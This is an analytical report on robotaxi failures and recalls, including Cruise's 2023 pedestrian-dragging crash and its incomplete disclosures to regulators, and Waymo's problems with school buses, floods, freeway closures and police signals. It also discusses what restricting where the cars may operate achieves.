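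Koopman suspects that Cruise designed the cars this way because stranded robotaxis had drawn criticism for blocking streets. That was a legitimate concern, but it did not require the car to leave immediately. Koopman proposes that a robotaxi should wait briefly after a collision for a remote assistant to look at the scene. Waiting would briefly hold up traffic in most minor collisions, but it would probably have prevented the dragging in this case.

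The pullover was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that the name is misleading, because the engineering standard defines it only as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over is a reasonable default when a sensor fails on an ordinary road, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. A fallback can therefore be out-of-distribution too, if the emergency that triggers it differs from the ones its designers had in mind.

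Fallbacks are also more likely to fail when they rely on the same information as the system they back up. If the main system fails with probability p and the fallback with probability q, the chance that both fail is p × q only if the failures are independent. The failures in this crash were not independent, because the software's poor tracking of the woman contributed to the late braking and also gave the collision system the wrong point of impact. The fallback was therefore most likely to fail when the car needed it. The wheel monitor, by contrast, worked because it did not depend on the cameras or lidar.

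The cause was therefore both an unfamiliar situation and a bad design assumption. An unusual crash put the woman on the ground in front of the robotaxi, but a person could end up there in more ordinary ways, such as by falling off a bicycle. Cruise described the defect in these broader terms in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), saying it could arise after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

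Cruise estimated that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The human benchmark in Waymo's data is about one crash causing serious injury or death every five million miles. Depending on where in Cruise's range the true rate falls, between two and about twenty flaws like this one would be enough to make a fleet about as dangerous as human drivers.

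The recall covered all 950 copies of the driverless software. Cruise updated the collision detection system and said that with the update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. This addressed the dragging, but in the filing Cruise mentioned no change to how its cars approached pedestrians or anticipated other people's collisions.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's managers spent most of the first night trying to correct news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. At 3:45 the next morning, the company's director of systems integrity posted that the robotaxi had moved after the impact, and confirmed to a colleague that he believed the woman had been underneath. By the time Cruise began briefing officials a few hours later, more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging.

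| Audience | What Cruise said on 3 October | When Cruise provided the rest |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Did not mention the dragging in a briefing or a written report | Sent the full video that afternoon; corrected the written account on 3 November |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Did not mention the dragging; the two sides dispute which video Cruise showed | Uploaded the full video on 13 October |
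| CPUC | Did not mention the dragging in a phone call | Sent the full video on 19 October |
| San Francisco police, fire and transport officials | Played the full video several times and answered questions about the dragging | The same day |
| Journalists | Said that the car had stopped immediately, and showed a video that ended before the dragging | Published an account on 24 October |

Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging at the briefings and then wait for questions, an approach employees described as letting the video "speak for itself". At the NHTSA briefing, the presenter's home internet connection kept failing, and the officials never saw the end of the video properly. Nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. Notes from a preparatory meeting that morning indicate that the company's deputy general counsel considered the dragging the "biggest issue".

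The DMV, which issues permits for driverless cars, said the video it saw at a briefing with Cruise ended when the robotaxi first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Most of the Cruise employees at the briefing remembered playing the full version, though one agreed with the DMV. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, and that connection problems had probably kept the officials from seeing the dragging.

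The briefing for city officials supports that explanation. The video played without interruption, and an official soon asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Two Cruise employees were also seeing the full video for the first time, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning". If the DMV's officials had seen that movement clearly, at least one of them would probably have asked about it.

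The omission of the dragging from Cruise's written reports to NHTSA is harder to blame on technology. The agency requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's first report ended at the collision. Cruise had a paralegal write it, and he told Quinn Emanuel that he hadn't known about the dragging. Koopman points out that the deputy general counsel approved the draft. In a second report a week later, Cruise said there were no updates. It included the dragging only in its third report, after GM had pressed it to.

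Cruise treated the press worse. Its communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, hours after senior members of the team knew this was false. Managers had discussed correcting the statement but decided against it, partly because they feared another round of coverage. Forbes published the first report of the dragging on 6 October, and its source was a San Francisco politician.

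Cruise also kept its cars on the road. On the afternoon after the crash, its safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the cars' overall safety data did not justify grounding them. Cruise did not pause its operations nationwide until 26 October, although every driverless car in the fleet had the same flaw.

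By then, the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in California. In its order of 24 October, the department said that the crash raised doubts about whether the cars could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise had made the cars' safety harder to judge by failing to disclose the pullover.

### How far to trust the company's investigation

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers, who were working for Cruise and GM, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Some contractors who had been at the scene declined to talk or did not reply, in some cases after Cruise had laid them off. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and did not examine the company's wider safety practices. Koopman recommends assuming that both firms presented the facts as favourably to Cruise as they could.

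He also objects that Exponent kept changing its standard of comparison. Exponent credits the robotaxi with superhuman confidence when the car accelerates towards a pedestrian, then excuses it for reacting no faster than a person would. This is a reasonable criticism of Exponent's judgements, but it casts little doubt on the timeline, which comes from the car's own recordings and includes much that is damaging to Cruise.

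The Quinn Emanuel report repeats Cruise's statement that this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. But NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, counted five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. The two counts may cover different periods or kinds of driving, but neither document explains the difference.

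The most important disagreement is about whether Cruise meant to mislead regulators. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead them. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the first day and showed it to city officials, which is good evidence that it was not trying to hide the dragging. But the lawyers also heard that employees had been relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging, and one employee recalled hearing that the company had "dodged a bullet".

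Ten months later, Cruise accepted a criminal charge and admitted to providing a false record to NHTSA with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission doesn't completely contradict the lawyers' account, because the charge concerned the written report, while their strongest evidence of good faith concerned the videos. A negotiated settlement is also different from a verdict after a trial. Still, the admission is a good reason to treat Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent as provisional, as the lawyers themselves described it.

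### The end of Cruise

Under the criminal settlement, Cruise paid a $500,000 fine and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if the company met certain conditions. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise also disclosed that it had added missing details to four other crash reports, so the October omission was not the only one. The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). The injured woman received a settlement of at least $8 million, as Claims Journal reported in *GM Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits to Submitting False Report, Will Pay Fine* (2024).

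The three fines came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a company of Cruise's size. Cruise lost more than $700 million in the third quarter of 2023 alone, according to Insurance Journal (2023), or about $2.1 million every seven hours. GM was forecasting that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

Losing its permits and its managers hurt the company far more. Vogt, the chief product officer and the head of communications left, and Cruise said that nine more people had departed in December 2023 because of its response to the crash. It also cut about a quarter of its workforce. Cruise resumed driving with human supervisors in May 2024, but that December GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it.

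Koopman argued in 2024 that the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was the main reason Cruise had to stop operating. This plausibly explains the suspension, although the DMV also had safety concerns. It is less clear that it explains GM's decision a year later to stop funding Cruise, which was already losing money quickly before the crash. Nobody can say whether GM would have kept funding the company if it had been candid from the start.

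NHTSA investigated whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians in general, a broader question than why one car had pulled over. It closed the investigation in January 2025 without answering that question, citing the recall and the fact that none of the cars were still on public roads.

The crash also shows why regulators need companies to be open about individual failures. A fallback runs only after something else has gone wrong, so a fault in it can stay hidden through millions of miles of good driving. Cruise's estimate of how often the flaw would cause serious harm implies at most about a 40 percent chance of seeing even one such case in five million miles. The DMV and NHTSA could not have found the problem from crash rates, so they had to learn about it from a single crash for which Cruise had the recordings.

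## Which unusual situations have defeated robotaxis, and did the fixes hold?

Cruise's cars left the streets before anyone could see how well its repair worked. Other failures have a longer public record because companies must file their recalls with NHTSA, which also publishes many of the questions it sends them. Several repairs appear to have lasted, but robotaxis kept illegally passing stopped school buses, the failure that has drawn the most attention, even after a repair meant to prevent it.

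| What happened | Date | Remedy | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe | 18 March 2018 | Uber revised its tracking and braking software | Uber sold the programme in 2020 |
| A Cruise car hit an articulated bus in San Francisco | 23 March 2023 | Update within days | No known repeat, but the fleet stopped driving that October |
| Two Waymo cars hit a towed pickup in Phoenix | 11 December 2023 | Update complete by 12 January 2024 | No further recall for towed vehicles |
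| Waymo cars hit gates and chains | 2022 to 2024 | Software release of 7 November 2024 | No further recall for barriers |
| Waymo cars passed stopped school buses | From September 2025 | Update complete on 17 November 2025 | More violations |
| A Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica | 23 January 2026 | No recall | Federal investigations |
| A Waymo car did not stay stopped for an officer's signals | 2026 | Update complete on 6 November 2026 | Too early to tell |

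### Objects that the software misread

The Uber crash was the first in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit her at 39 mph. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, so the car was not a robotaxi, but its software was driving. In a 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did.

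The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. As a result, although she was walking steadily into the car's path, the software kept treating her as a new and often stationary object. Uber's engineers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and a built-in delay then held back the brakes for another second. Uber had added the delay because false alarms were making its cars brake hard.

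The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber removed the delay and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. In a simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before impact. This is weak evidence, because engineers are almost certain to succeed when they rerun a crash they have already studied. Uber never ran a driverless service of its own, so nobody found out how the fix would have performed in ordinary traffic.

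Cruise's bus crash came from a different tracking error. The bus had two sections joined by a flexible hinge. The robotaxi had detected the front section before the rear section blocked its view. Its software kept predicting the whole bus's movement from the expected path of the hidden front section, so the car braked too late for the rear section, even though that section was visible. The car was going about 10 mph and nobody was hurt. Cruise recalled all 300 copies of the software.

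The pickup in Phoenix was also one half of a two-part vehicle. In both crashes, the software seems to have relied more on an assumption about how the parts should move than on sensor evidence of where the nearer part was. Cruise's recall notice had been public for eight months when the Phoenix crash happened, but the repair applied only to Cruise's own software.

Waymo's collisions with gates and chains were more frequent and less serious. The company knew of 16 between 2022 and late 2024, none of which injured anyone. Chains across driveways may have been hard to detect because they are so thin that they reflect few laser pulses. But detecting an object doesn't always prevent a crash. In May 2024 a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove into a wooden utility pole at 8 mph, and Waymo traced the crash partly to a setting that underrated the damage poles could do.

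NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo vehicles whose software was older than the release of 7 November 2024. Waymo filed it six months after that release, so the recall mainly put an existing repair on the public record. NHTSA closed its investigation of the gate and chain crashes in July 2025.

At the earlier rate of sixteen collisions in roughly 50 million miles, the cars would have had about 70 more by June 2026. Dozens of repeats would have been hard to miss in the federal crash reports, so the fix has probably held.

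The evidence on the towed pickup is weaker because a single incident is a poor basis for estimating a rate. Waymo had driven about seven million rider-only miles when its cars hit the truck, and it has driven more than 260 million since without a repeat. At one such incident every seven million miles, it would have had more than thirty repeats. But the 95 percent Poisson interval for one observed event starts at about 0.025 events per seven million miles, and at that rate Waymo would have expected only about one repeat, so the absence of any could be luck.

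### One fault in every car

The Phoenix crashes are a clear example of a common-mode failure. Suppose one human driver in a hundred would misjudge a pickup hanging diagonally behind a tow truck. If two drivers encounter it separately, the chance that both hit it is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in ten thousand. Now suppose a robotaxi's software would misjudge one such scene in a hundred. If one car fails, the next car with the same software will probably fail too, so the chance that both hit the pickup is close to one in a hundred.

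If a hundred independent drivers each have a one percent chance of crashing, there will usually be zero, one or two crashes. If a hundred robotaxis have the same one percent chance but share a fault completely, there will be no crashes 99 times out of 100 and a hundred crashes the other time. The expected number of crashes is the same, but shared software makes them bunch together. Real fleets fall somewhere between these cases because cars reach a scene at different angles and speeds, though the two Waymo cars in Phoenix approached the pickup in much the same way.

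This affects what a company should do after the first failure. When a robotaxi hits a strangely towed truck, every car in the fleet is suspect until engineers know why, whereas a human driver's crash gives police no reason to suspect the next driver. A fleet also has an advantage over human drivers, because the company could warn its other cars as soon as one hits something. In Phoenix, a second Waymo car hit the same truck a few minutes after the first, despite whatever the company knew by then.

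Updates can spread a new fault in the same way. In autumn 2025, cars in two cities hundreds of miles apart began making the same mistake within weeks of a software release.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children and wait until it has finished. The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. In most states the rule applies to traffic in both directions, unless a median divides the road.

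In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the bus's right, crossed in front of the bus close to children who were getting off, and turned left around it. It passed the barrier arm at the front of the bus and the stop arm on the far side. The bus may have hidden the stop arm from the side street, but a driver there could still have seen a school bus with children getting off.

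In its December 2025 recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traced the main fault to a software release that it produced on 20 August and had deployed widely by mid-September. Waymo's software has a feature meant to keep robotaxis from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the release introduced a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. With the new method, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing.

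Each part of this design makes sense on its own. Robotaxis have annoyed cities by blocking traffic, and better forecasts ought to make driving safer. The mistake was to put keeping out of the way ahead of the duty to stay stopped. The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour, so an update meant to improve the cars made them worse around school buses.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's engineers noticed in October that such events were becoming more common and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo installed it in stages from 5 November and had updated every affected car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The updated software no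 longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

The Austin school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo knew of 12 citations for such violations and of no collisions.

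The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo agreed to file a recall but refused to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). If the repair had worked fully, a suspension would have achieved little by then. It would have been much more useful in October, when Waymo knew that its cars were passing buses more often and had not yet changed the software.

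Stopped school buses are too common for this failure to be explained by the rarity of the situation, and even a low failure rate can mean frequent failures. If a fleet met a hundred stopped buses a day and handled 999 out of 1,000 correctly, it would still pass one illegally every ten days on average. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate the real rate, but the answer is not public.

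Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall, but the company did not include the figures in its report. On 12 January 2026, five other vehicles passed an Austin school bus that a Waymo car also passed, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school district can try to deter those drivers by fining them individually, but it cannot deter driving software, so the only remedy is for the company to repair the software correctly.

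### Did the school-bus repair work?

At first the update seemed to have worked. Waymo counted 12 citations, the last dated 14 November, three days before it finished the update. In early January, Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that the Austin district's total had risen only from 19 to 20, although part of that period was the winter holiday.

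The incident on 12 January followed, and another happened two days later with a bus on a special-needs route. The car on 12 January was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it drove on only after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active. The repair had dealt with a different cause of leaving too early.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo reported the repair complete. It will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

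NHTSA opens a recall query when it has reason to doubt that an earlier recall solved the problem. A query is not a finding. The agency collects evidence from the company, then may close the query without further action or press for a new or wider recall. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which compared the agency's filing with press reports, also distinguishes a query from a finding and adds that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

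Without the total, "a majority" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine school weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. The following year had about 35 school weeks, and the fleet was growing. If the repair had made no difference, at least four-fifths of the incidents should have come after it, assuming that NHTSA's list covers the whole period evenly. If the share was only just over half, the weekly rate had fallen by about three-quarters. The agency's statement is consistent with a repair that did nothing or one that prevented most violations, but not one that prevented them all.

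The public counts are also hard to reconcile. The Austin district had documented 19 violations by 24 November 2025. If NHTSA's list includes all of them, a similar number of incidents must have happened later for most to fall after the repair. The press has reported far fewer later incidents than that. NHTSA may have obtained others from Waymo's own records, or it may have counted differently, since its summary mentions only eight citations from Austin.

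NHTSA also defined the problem more broadly than Waymo did. The recall covered cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then went on too soon. NHTSA asked about any case in which a car passed a bus that was loading, unloading or preparing to do either, including cases where the car never stopped. Waymo could therefore have fixed the fault it described and still had other kinds of violations.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Citations are an incomplete measure. Waymo knew of 12 citations when the two school districts had documented 25 violations between them, and the first case in Waymo's own chronology produced no citation. A district usually needs a camera on the bus to catch the car, and school was out for more than two months of the period since March.

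Even so, the claim is some evidence if it is accurate. Waymo received its 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 over the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. A drop to zero would be very unlikely to happen by chance, though it could also mean that the districts had become less thorough about sending tickets.

NHTSA and Waymo may well both be right. The November 2025 update probably removed one cause and left others, and Waymo's later changes may have fixed most of those by the spring. In that case, the recall remedy was inadequate even if the cars now behave properly. Dates for the later incidents would largely settle the question, because they would show whether the violations stopped in March or continued without being ticketed.

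### Police hand signals and a school street

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November 2026 for a failure that looks very similar. Its cars stopped correctly when an officer directing traffic signalled them to, but did not always stay stopped. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that a Waymo recall followed a collision in which one of the company's cars had been obeying an officer and something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo completed the corrective update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. No one knows yet whether the fix will last.

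The software probably treated the officer's instruction as lapsing once it could no longer detect the officer. A human driver would remember being told to wait. Uber's software had a similar weakness, since it discarded a pedestrian's history when her label changed. Cruise's software made the opposite mistake with the bus, relying too heavily on something it could no longer detect. Engineers therefore can't solve the problem just by making the software rely more, or less, on earlier detections. How much it should rely on them depends on what has gone out of view and what that person or object was doing at the time.

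Hand signals are also less standardised than a school bus's signals. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, points out that the person waving a car through a red light may not be an officer, and that an officer may divert traffic onto a highway where the robotaxi is not allowed to go. Hogan sees driving as partly social, with people improvising rules when the usual ones break down. He expects Waymo to solve these cases one at a time, as human drivers do. But people also learn general habits from individual cases, such as holding back whenever a police car behaves oddly, and it is much less clear whether Waymo's fixes generalise in this way.

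The Santa Monica crash involved a subtler judgement about context. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says that the car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time. Other children, a crossing guard and several other double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child had minor injuries.

Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so on those figures the robotaxi hit the child with less than a fifth of the energy that a human-driven car would have. If the model is right, the software reacted very well once it could see the child.

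NHTSA is instead asking whether the car should already have been going more slowly, given where it was. Even a slightly lower speed could have mattered a great deal, because braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would, over the same distance, bring it to a complete stop from about 16 mph (√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9). Waymo's comparison with a human driver cannot settle this if, as seems likely, the hypothetical driver approaches at the same speed as the robotaxi. A careful parent who saw the crossing guard and the row of double-parked cars might have been driving at 10 mph.

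No one has shown that the software had a defect in this case. The agency is also examining whether the car stayed within the posted speed limit and what it did after the impact.

### Why some repairs last

TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* covered a recall in June 2026, and Waymo filed two more in November, for a total of eight. The first three concerned collisions with a towed pickup, a utility pole, and gates and chains. The five since December 2025 concerned whether a car should drive past a school bus, into floodwater, through a freeway construction zone, along a closed lane, or across an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. In the flood recall, the car might detect the flooded lane and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

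Repairs to the first kind of fault seem to last longer, as we would expect. A car should never drive into a pole, whatever street it is on. Engineers can also replay thousands of recorded scenes, compare the software's estimate of each object's position with its actual position, and measure whether an update reduced the error. An improvement made for one alley is likely to help in all of them.

To obey the law around a stopped school bus, the software has to recognise the bus, read its lights and stop arm, work out whether a median exempts oncoming traffic from stopping, and put stopping, when required, ahead of its other aims, such as keeping out of the way. An error at any of these steps can produce the same violation, so fixing one step may not prevent it. This is consistent with what happened in Austin after November 2025.

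Waiting also gives the software many chances to be wrong. Suppose it reconsiders its decision every second and has a chance ε of wrongly moving off each time. The probability that it waits correctly for T seconds is (1 − ε)ᵀ. If ε is one in a thousand, the car would leave a 30-second stop too early about 3 percent of the time. This is only a rough model, because real errors are not independent. But it helps explain why cars that stopped correctly for buses and officers did not always stay stopped, and why Cruise's car stopped and then set off again with a woman underneath it.

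Mistakes about context are harder to count, too. When a car passes a school bus, there is often no record unless the bus has a camera, whereas hitting a gate leaves a dent and a crash report. Engineers therefore have less evidence for judging whether a fix worked. Freeway lane closures have been an exception, because police and road crews were there to see the cars come through. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, and Rivers reported that three Waymo cars drove into a closed lane three days after a software update on 6 November 2026 that was meant to reduce their exposure to closed lanes.

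The division between objects and rules is imprecise. The school-bus fault began with a change in how the software forecast other vehicles' intentions, and the towed pickup was also a forecasting error. The recent fixes have also been in use for less time, and in a much larger fleet, which will expose any weakness sooner. Eight recalls are too few to support a general conclusion.

Developers could keep a car stopped by forbidding it to move until it detects a clear signal that the bus or the officer has released it, but sensors can miss that signal too. If a car fails to detect that a stop arm has folded back in, it will block the road, possibly in front of an ambulance. Complaints of this kind led Waymo to add the feature for keeping out of the way. The usual solution is to let a stuck car request help from a person, but when the car in Austin did so on 12 January, the person gave it the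 wrong answer.

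## What does limiting where a robotaxi may drive achieve?

If the driving software mishandles a situation and a remote assistant might too, a company can keep its cars away from places where that situation is likely. Waymo restricted its freeway driving three times in 2026 for this reason, and also took its cars off some flood-prone roads. These limits took effect quickly but did not fix the software's weaknesses. New incidents followed both times the cars returned to freeways.

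### How a boundary makes testing possible

An operational design domain usually starts with a map. Before a company starts service in a city, people drive its sensor-equipped cars along the streets, and engineers record the lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The software can then compare what the sensors detect with the map. Testing typically moves from simulation to public roads with a trained driver at the wheel, then to driverless cars without public passengers, and finally to paying passengers. Waymo's process includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). California enforces some of these stages by requiring separate DMV permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public.

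A company can add a new type of road in the same gradual way. Paoletto reports that Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025.

The boundary reduces the number of combinations of driving conditions that engineers must test. Suppose they sort driving into six types of road, five kinds of weather and four times of day, which makes 120 combinations. Ruling out two types of road and two kinds of weather leaves 48. Engineers can also drive every street in the area many times and check the software at each traffic light and school zone, which nobody could do for all roads everywhere.

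A boundary also makes clear which conditions the test results apply to. The rule of three holds only for conditions like those in which the cars have driven. A fleet that drives 100 million miles on city streets without a particular failure has shown that its rate there is probably below 3 per 100 million miles. If the fleet then drives its first million miles on freeways without that failure, the upper limit for freeways is 3 per million miles, a hundred times looser. The street miles are little evidence of how the cars will handle a closed on-ramp.

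Speed is one reason that freeways need their own testing. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car at 65 mph needs about three and a half times as far to stop as a car at 35 mph. The usual fallback, stopping in the lane, is also more dangerous on a freeway, where it could cause a serious crash, than on a side street, where it is mostly a nuisance.

Some parts of a boundary are much easier to enforce than others. If a company removes a road from its routing map, the cars will not plan trips along it. Staff can also watch the forecast and withdraw cars before a storm. But a road crew can close a lane without the map showing it, and a burst pipe can flood a street on a dry day. In those cases a car will stay out only if it recognises the hazard itself, and the boundary was meant to avoid relying on that ability.

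### Floods

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. The incident happened in San Antonio, Texas, according to TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*, and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled all 3,791 cars it had equipped for driverless operation.

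On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed what NHTSA's recall report calls the "approved scope of operation". The company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This first remedy did not change how the software responds to water. In ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*, Waymo said that it was working on additional software safeguards. NHTSA treated the new limits as an interim measure. In its letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency required the company to amend its report to describe the full remedy.

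The difference between excluding a hazard and repairing the software is easy to express. The expected number of failures is roughly

F = E × p

where E is the number of times the cars meet the hazard and p is the chance that they mishandle it. Keeping cars away from flood-prone roads lowers E. Teaching them to stop at deep water lowers p.

Lowering E is usually faster than repairing the software. Waymo applied the flood limits to every car within a day, whereas engineers have to write, test and install a software repair, and may find, as with the school buses, that it was incomplete. But to lower E, the company has to guess where the hazard will be. If it uses forecasts and maps to predict nine floods in ten, the cars will meet 90 percent fewer floods but will be just as likely as before to drive into the tenth. The limits also keep cars off many wet roads that never flood, so the company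 gives up more service than it would by avoiding only the flooded roads.

Keeping robotaxis away from a hazard also prevents them from producing evidence about how well they handle it. A fleet that avoids floods for a year will probably have a clean record on floods, but that record is almost no help in judging whether the software has improved. Engineers have to test that in simulation, on a closed course or with a supervised car.

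### Roadworks on the freeway

Freeway access made robotaxis useful for longer trips. According to *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* (Knutsson, 2026), Waymo first offered public freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. It later added Miami and Austin. By the summer of 2026, a passenger could ride from San Francisco down the Peninsula to San Jose, or to the city's airport.

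Five months after the opening, on 11 April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones. They did so five more times on 19 April. These were the first incursions listed in Waymo's later recall report. Road crews had planned the closures, so better information about them might have kept the cars away. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

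The next incursions happened less than a month later, and better closure notices might not have prevented them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off an adjacent closed lane and entered lanes where crews were working. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a post from the next day in which a passenger described a car that "blasted through cones", swerved around large trucks and sped away from police.

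Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo did not say which hazards, but a car might, for example, have driven between two cones to avoid traffic ahead. Like the school-bus fault, the second cause was a misplaced priority.

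Those 13 incursions happened on only three dates. Because the cars share software, the 13 provide less information than 13 independent failures would. They also suggest that early success on a new type of road can be misleading, since a fleet can go months without meeting the kind of closure it can't handle, and then several cars may meet one on the same day.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and its safety board decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered 3,871 cars, all capable of driving on freeways without a human driver. When Waymo first described the recall to NHTSA, it had not yet deployed a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the interim. It installed new software between 16 and 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, raised their priority relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be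 in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks better, which made its limits on where the cars could drive more precise.

Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. But Barmann reported on 30 July that the company was only then reopening freeways to the public, starting in Phoenix, with the Bay Area and Los Angeles to follow within days. In the five weeks between, Waymo probably drove on freeways without paying passengers, which would fit its usual staged approach.

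### The second withdrawal

Public freeway service lasted about three and a half months this time. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo recorded eight incidents in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers. Three more cars did so on 9 November, after Waymo updated its software on 6 November.

A Waymo car then mishandled a different kind of closure on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the lanes behind them to clear the road ahead. The Waymo car tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. No map could have marked this closure, because it was moving with the traffic.

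California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesman called driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. He said the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incursions. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains that the order applies to Waymo's permits for both public deployment and driverless testing. Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel, and says it is doing so.

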